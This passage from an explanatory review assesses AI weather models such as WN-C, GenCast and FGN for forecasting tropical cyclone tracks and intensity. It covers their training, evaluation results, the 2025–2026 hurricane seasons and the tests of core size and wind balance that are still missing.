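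WN-C takes two successive weather states and predicts the next, six hours later, along with the storm maps. Only the weather maps go back in as input for the following step. A tracking program then reads the storm maps as follows:

1. Estimate the storm's next position from its recent movement.
2. Find the highest centre probability within 250 km of that estimate.
3. Average the positions around that point, weighted by probability, to place the centre more precisely than the grid allows.
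4. Read the wind, pressure and size values at the centre.
5. Adjust any impossible combination, such as 64-knot winds that reach farther out than 34-knot winds.

### How the training avoids blurring

WN-C is an ensemble model, so it produces many different forecasts from the same starting point. During training, it makes two forecasts, $x_1$ and $x_2$, at each step. If the true value is $y$, the score to minimize is

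$$S = \frac{|x_1-y| + |x_2-y|}{2} - \frac{|x_1-x_2|}{2}.$$

The first term penalizes errors, and the second rewards the two forecasts for differing. In the earlier example, a storm has a 70 percent chance of peaking at 40 metres per second and a 30 percent chance of peaking at 60. A network that always predicts 40 gets an average score of 6. A network that predicts 40 in 70 percent of its forecasts and 60 in the rest gets a better score of 4.2. Unlike ordinary absolute error, this score rewards a network for producing violent storms as often as they occur.

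The forecasts vary because 32 random numbers enter every layer of the network and affect the whole globe at once. This encourages each forecast to be consistent from place to place, although the score measures every location and variable separately. The researchers also trained four copies of the network and drew an equal number of forecasts from each.

A 15-day forecast takes just under a minute on one of Google's AI processors, and many processors can run different forecasts at the same time. That makes ensembles of 1,000 forecasts practical, compared with the usual 50. The larger number matters for rare events. For example, a factory that can spend $1,000 on protection against a $1 million loss should act when the chance of damaging wind exceeds 0.1 percent. An ensemble of 50 can't measure such a small chance directly, because each forecast represents a probability of 2 percent. For users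 with this ratio of cost to loss, 1,000 forecasts were more valuable seven days ahead than 50 were five days ahead.

### Results for 2023 to 2025

The researchers settled on the model's design using storms from 2022, then retrained it for each test year using only data from earlier years. They scored the forecasts against best tracks for storms worldwide in 2023 and 2024, and for storms in the Atlantic and eastern Pacific in 2025.

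In the first two years, WN-C's average position error after five days was 230 km, compared with 335 km for GenCast and 370 km for ECMWF's physics-based ensemble. The ECMWF ensemble's error reached 230 km after about three and three-quarter days, so WN-C gave just over 30 hours more warning at the same accuracy.

The intensity results are more striking because the AI models of 2023 had done so badly. In three-day forecasts, WN-C's error in maximum wind was 3.75 knots smaller than that of HAFS, the American hurricane model. The researchers equate this gain with about ten years of progress in physics-based intensity forecasting. The advantage was statistically significant from half a day to three and a quarter days ahead. WN-C also predicted how far 34-knot winds would extend better than HAFS did.

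Forecasts of rapid intensification improved too, although many were still wrong. The researchers used a score that divides the number of correct warnings by the total of correct warnings, false alarms and missed events. WN-C raised the best score from just under 0.3 to 0.5. At 0.5, false alarms and misses together are as common as correct warnings.

Physics-based models still help with intensity. The researchers tested weighted averages of WN-C and the NHC's existing consensus forecasts, using 2022 storms to choose the weights. WN-C received 75 percent of the weight for latitude and 89 percent for longitude, but only 42 percent for maximum wind. Adding WN-C reduced the consensus track error by 28 percent on average and the intensity error by 6 percent. At long forecast times, the existing consensus predicted intensity better than WN-C alone did.

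### Is a fine grid necessary?

WN-C predicts intensity better than HAFS at three days, even though its 0.25° input is far coarser. This is good evidence that predicting intensity doesn't require a grid fine enough to show the eyewall, as many forecasters had thought it did. Part of WN-C's short-range accuracy comes from a correction towards the storm's observed strength, but that correction fades to zero after 48 hours. The three-day advantage must therefore come from the model itself, which means that the coarse maps contain more information about intensity than researchers had recognized.

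This applies only to forecasting a storm's strength. The coarse map still can't show a narrow eyewall. WN-C avoids this problem by predicting the maximum wind as a separate number.

The system also gets fine detail from its training data and starting maps. The best tracks used to train it draw on aircraft and satellite observations of the storm's core, and the starting maps come from a physics-based model with a finer grid. The results therefore don't show that a forecasting system could work without high-resolution observations and analysis.

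### An evaluation of 178 cyclones

In October 2026, Chalumeau and colleagues published a broader test of three AI ensemble models: GenCast, FourCastNet 3 and FGN. They used 178 storms that reached hurricane strength, with 125 from 2021 to 2023 for models trained only on ERA5 and 53 from 2025 for models with further training on operational analyses.

For each storm, the researchers turned an ensemble's predicted positions into a probability map and looked up the value at the storm's actual position. A higher value is better. This method accounts for the whole range of predicted positions instead of only their average. The table shows how often each AI model beat ECMWF's physics-based ensemble.

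| Storms | AI model | Share of storms on which it beat ECMWF's ensemble |
|---|---|---|
| 2021–2023 | FourCastNet 3 | 58% |
| 2021–2023 | GenCast | 68% |
| 2025 | GenCast, with further training | 78% |
| 2025 | FGN | about 90% |

The comparison includes only storms that appeared in enough of each ensemble's forecasts, which left 106 in the first group and 41 in the second. FGN also placed the areas of strongest wind and lowest pressure most accurately. For that test, the researchers defined "strongest" relative to each model's own winds, so a model that produced weak storms could still score well.

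The peak winds remained too weak, even in models with better overall scores. In the 2021–2023 group, GenCast scored better overall around the cyclones than FourCastNet 3 but had a larger wind bias for about the first six days. In 2025, FGN beat GenCast on position and overall score, but the two underestimated peak winds by similar amounts.

These results also suggest that the weak winds come mainly from something other than blurring, such as weak storms in the training data. Blurring would remove fine detail from the models' maps, but FourCastNet 3 had as much as ERA5 at every scale, and FGN had more than the operational analyses. However, the detail was measured over the whole globe, so the cores of cyclones could still be blurred.

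FGN's extra detail may not be an advantage. Its pressure maps had more detail than the analyses, and the excess grew during the forecast, which could be a sign of noise. Noise in the pressure field can make a storm look out of balance, as it did in the Norwegian model Bris.

### The 2025 and 2026 seasons

Google DeepMind began publishing live cyclone forecasts in June 2025. That autumn, Local 10's *This hurricane season two forecast models stand out* (2025) reported preliminary figures from James Franklin, a retired NHC forecaster, in which DeepMind's model had the best track and intensity forecasts of any model in both the Atlantic and the eastern Pacific.

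The 2025 Atlantic season had three Category 5 hurricanes, and rapid intensification hurt the official intensity forecasts, according to CIRA's *New Publication*, a summary of the NHC's report on its forecasts that year. One of them, Hurricane Melissa, hit Jamaica. NOAA found that DeepMind's track forecasts for Melissa were comparable to or slightly better than the official ones and considerably better than those of every other individual model.

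ECMWF's AI model also had smaller track errors in 2025 than the NHC's official forecasts, but it showed essentially no skill at predicting intensity, according to Local 10's *AI weather models changing the hurricane forecast game* (2026). Training on best tracks probably explains much of why DeepMind's model did better on intensity, although the two models differ in other ways too.

DeepMind's model kept its lead in track forecasting in 2026. By early September, it was ahead of the official NHC forecasts in both the Atlantic and the Pacific, according to Franklin's figures in Local 10's *The AI hurricane model that continues to blow away the competition* (2026).

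The two types of model then disagreed about Hurricane Isaias, which struck Destin, Florida, on 9 October 2026 as a Category 2 storm. Lowry (2026), in *New Post-Isaias Analyses Show Not All AI Models are Created Equal*, reports that the physics-based models had favoured a weaker, slower storm making landfall farther west, near Louisiana or Mississippi, while the AI models predicted a stronger, faster one making landfall farther east.

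The company HurriLab scored the ensembles on track error and on how closely their forecasts agreed. DeepMind's models came first, followed by ECMWF's AI ensemble and a new American one, with the European and American physics-based ensembles well behind. More than three days ahead, DeepMind's models predicted the time of landfall to within a few hours, while the physics-based ensembles predicted it at least a day too late. An error that large can leave people too little time to evacuate.

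NHC director Michael Brennan told Meszaros (2026), in *How AI is transforming hurricane forecasts*, that DeepMind's intensity forecasts for Isaias were less accurate than the NHC's blend of models. This fits the *Nature* results, in which physics-based models still added useful information about intensity.

The evidence for better tracks is strong because it covers two seasons of live forecasts, which the developers couldn't have adjusted afterwards. The evidence on intensity in 2026 is thinner, since Isaias was the first Atlantic hurricane of the season. Most of these comparisons are also preliminary, and the people who made them have ties to the model. Franklin and HurriLab's founder, Wallace Hogsett, co-wrote the *Nature* paper. Franklin also co-wrote the 2024 study that found weak winds in earlier AI models, so he has published unfavourable results too.

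### Which of the Rice findings carry over?

Weng and Gori tested two older models, neither of which produces an ensemble in its standard form. The newer evidence is much more relevant to some of their findings than to others.

| Finding about Pangu-Weather and Aurora | Evidence from newer models |
|---|---|
| Realistic tracks | Carries over, with better accuracy in live forecasts |
| Realistic outer size | Probably carries over; WN-C predicts the reach of 34-knot winds well |
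| Storms too weak, most clearly in Pangu-Weather | Persists in the wind maps of GenCast and FGN; WN-C's separate wind forecasts are much better |
| Realistic extratropical transition | Little evidence; the WN-C scores exclude storms once they become extratropical |
| Cores too wide | No systematic test |
| Winds often inconsistent with the pressure field | No test of gradient wind balance |

No published study appears to have tested the wind maps of GenCast, FourCastNet 3, FGN or WN-C for core size or gradient wind balance. Chalumeau and colleagues came closest to testing balance by ranking the storms' peak winds and central pressures separately and comparing the rankings. The correlation was −0.83 for FGN and −0.84 for GenCast, close to the −0.88 in the operational analyses. But a rank correlation doesn't measure the size of an error. If a model made every wind 30 percent too weak and left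 the pressures alone, the correlation would be the same, even though none of the winds would fit the pressure field.

The best evidence on core size comes from the models that add finer detail. DaYu-TC produced a tighter ring of strong winds than its global network did in forecasts of Typhoon Koinu, and 3DTCR sharpened the cores of several typhoons. These examples are encouraging, but they can't show whether the models produce the right range of core sizes across a large set of storms.

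### Why accurate storm statistics aren't enough

WN-C predicts the radius of maximum wind directly, but the main results in the *Nature* paper don't include a score for this radius, so they don't show whether the model has solved the problem of wide cores. In training, the radius counted for only a tenth as much as maximum wind or central pressure.

WN-C's published intensity scores don't measure the accuracy of its wind maps, because the model predicts the storm's properties and the wind map as separate outputs that need not agree. For example, it could correctly predict a maximum wind of 65 metres per second at 25 km from the centre while its wind map showed a peak of 38 metres per second at 60 km. A surge model that uses the map would then simulate the effects of the weaker, wider storm. FGN uses the same type of network as WN-C, and its wind maps still contain storms that are too weak.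 Training on best tracks may have improved WN-C's maps, but the intensity scores can't confirm this.

The storm's properties are even less useful for checking balance, which has to hold at every distance from the centre. A central pressure, a peak wind and a few radii leave most of the wind and pressure profiles undefined. If an analyst rebuilt the storm from these numbers with a separate wind model, the balance would come from that model and wouldn't show whether WN-C's own wind and pressure maps are balanced.

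The missing test would be fairly easy to run because Chalumeau and colleagues took FGN's 2025 forecasts from an existing archive. Other researchers could measure the core sizes and balance of the same storms without running the model. They should compare each ensemble forecast separately with the operational analysis on the same grid, because averaging the forecasts would itself widen the cores and disrupt the balance.
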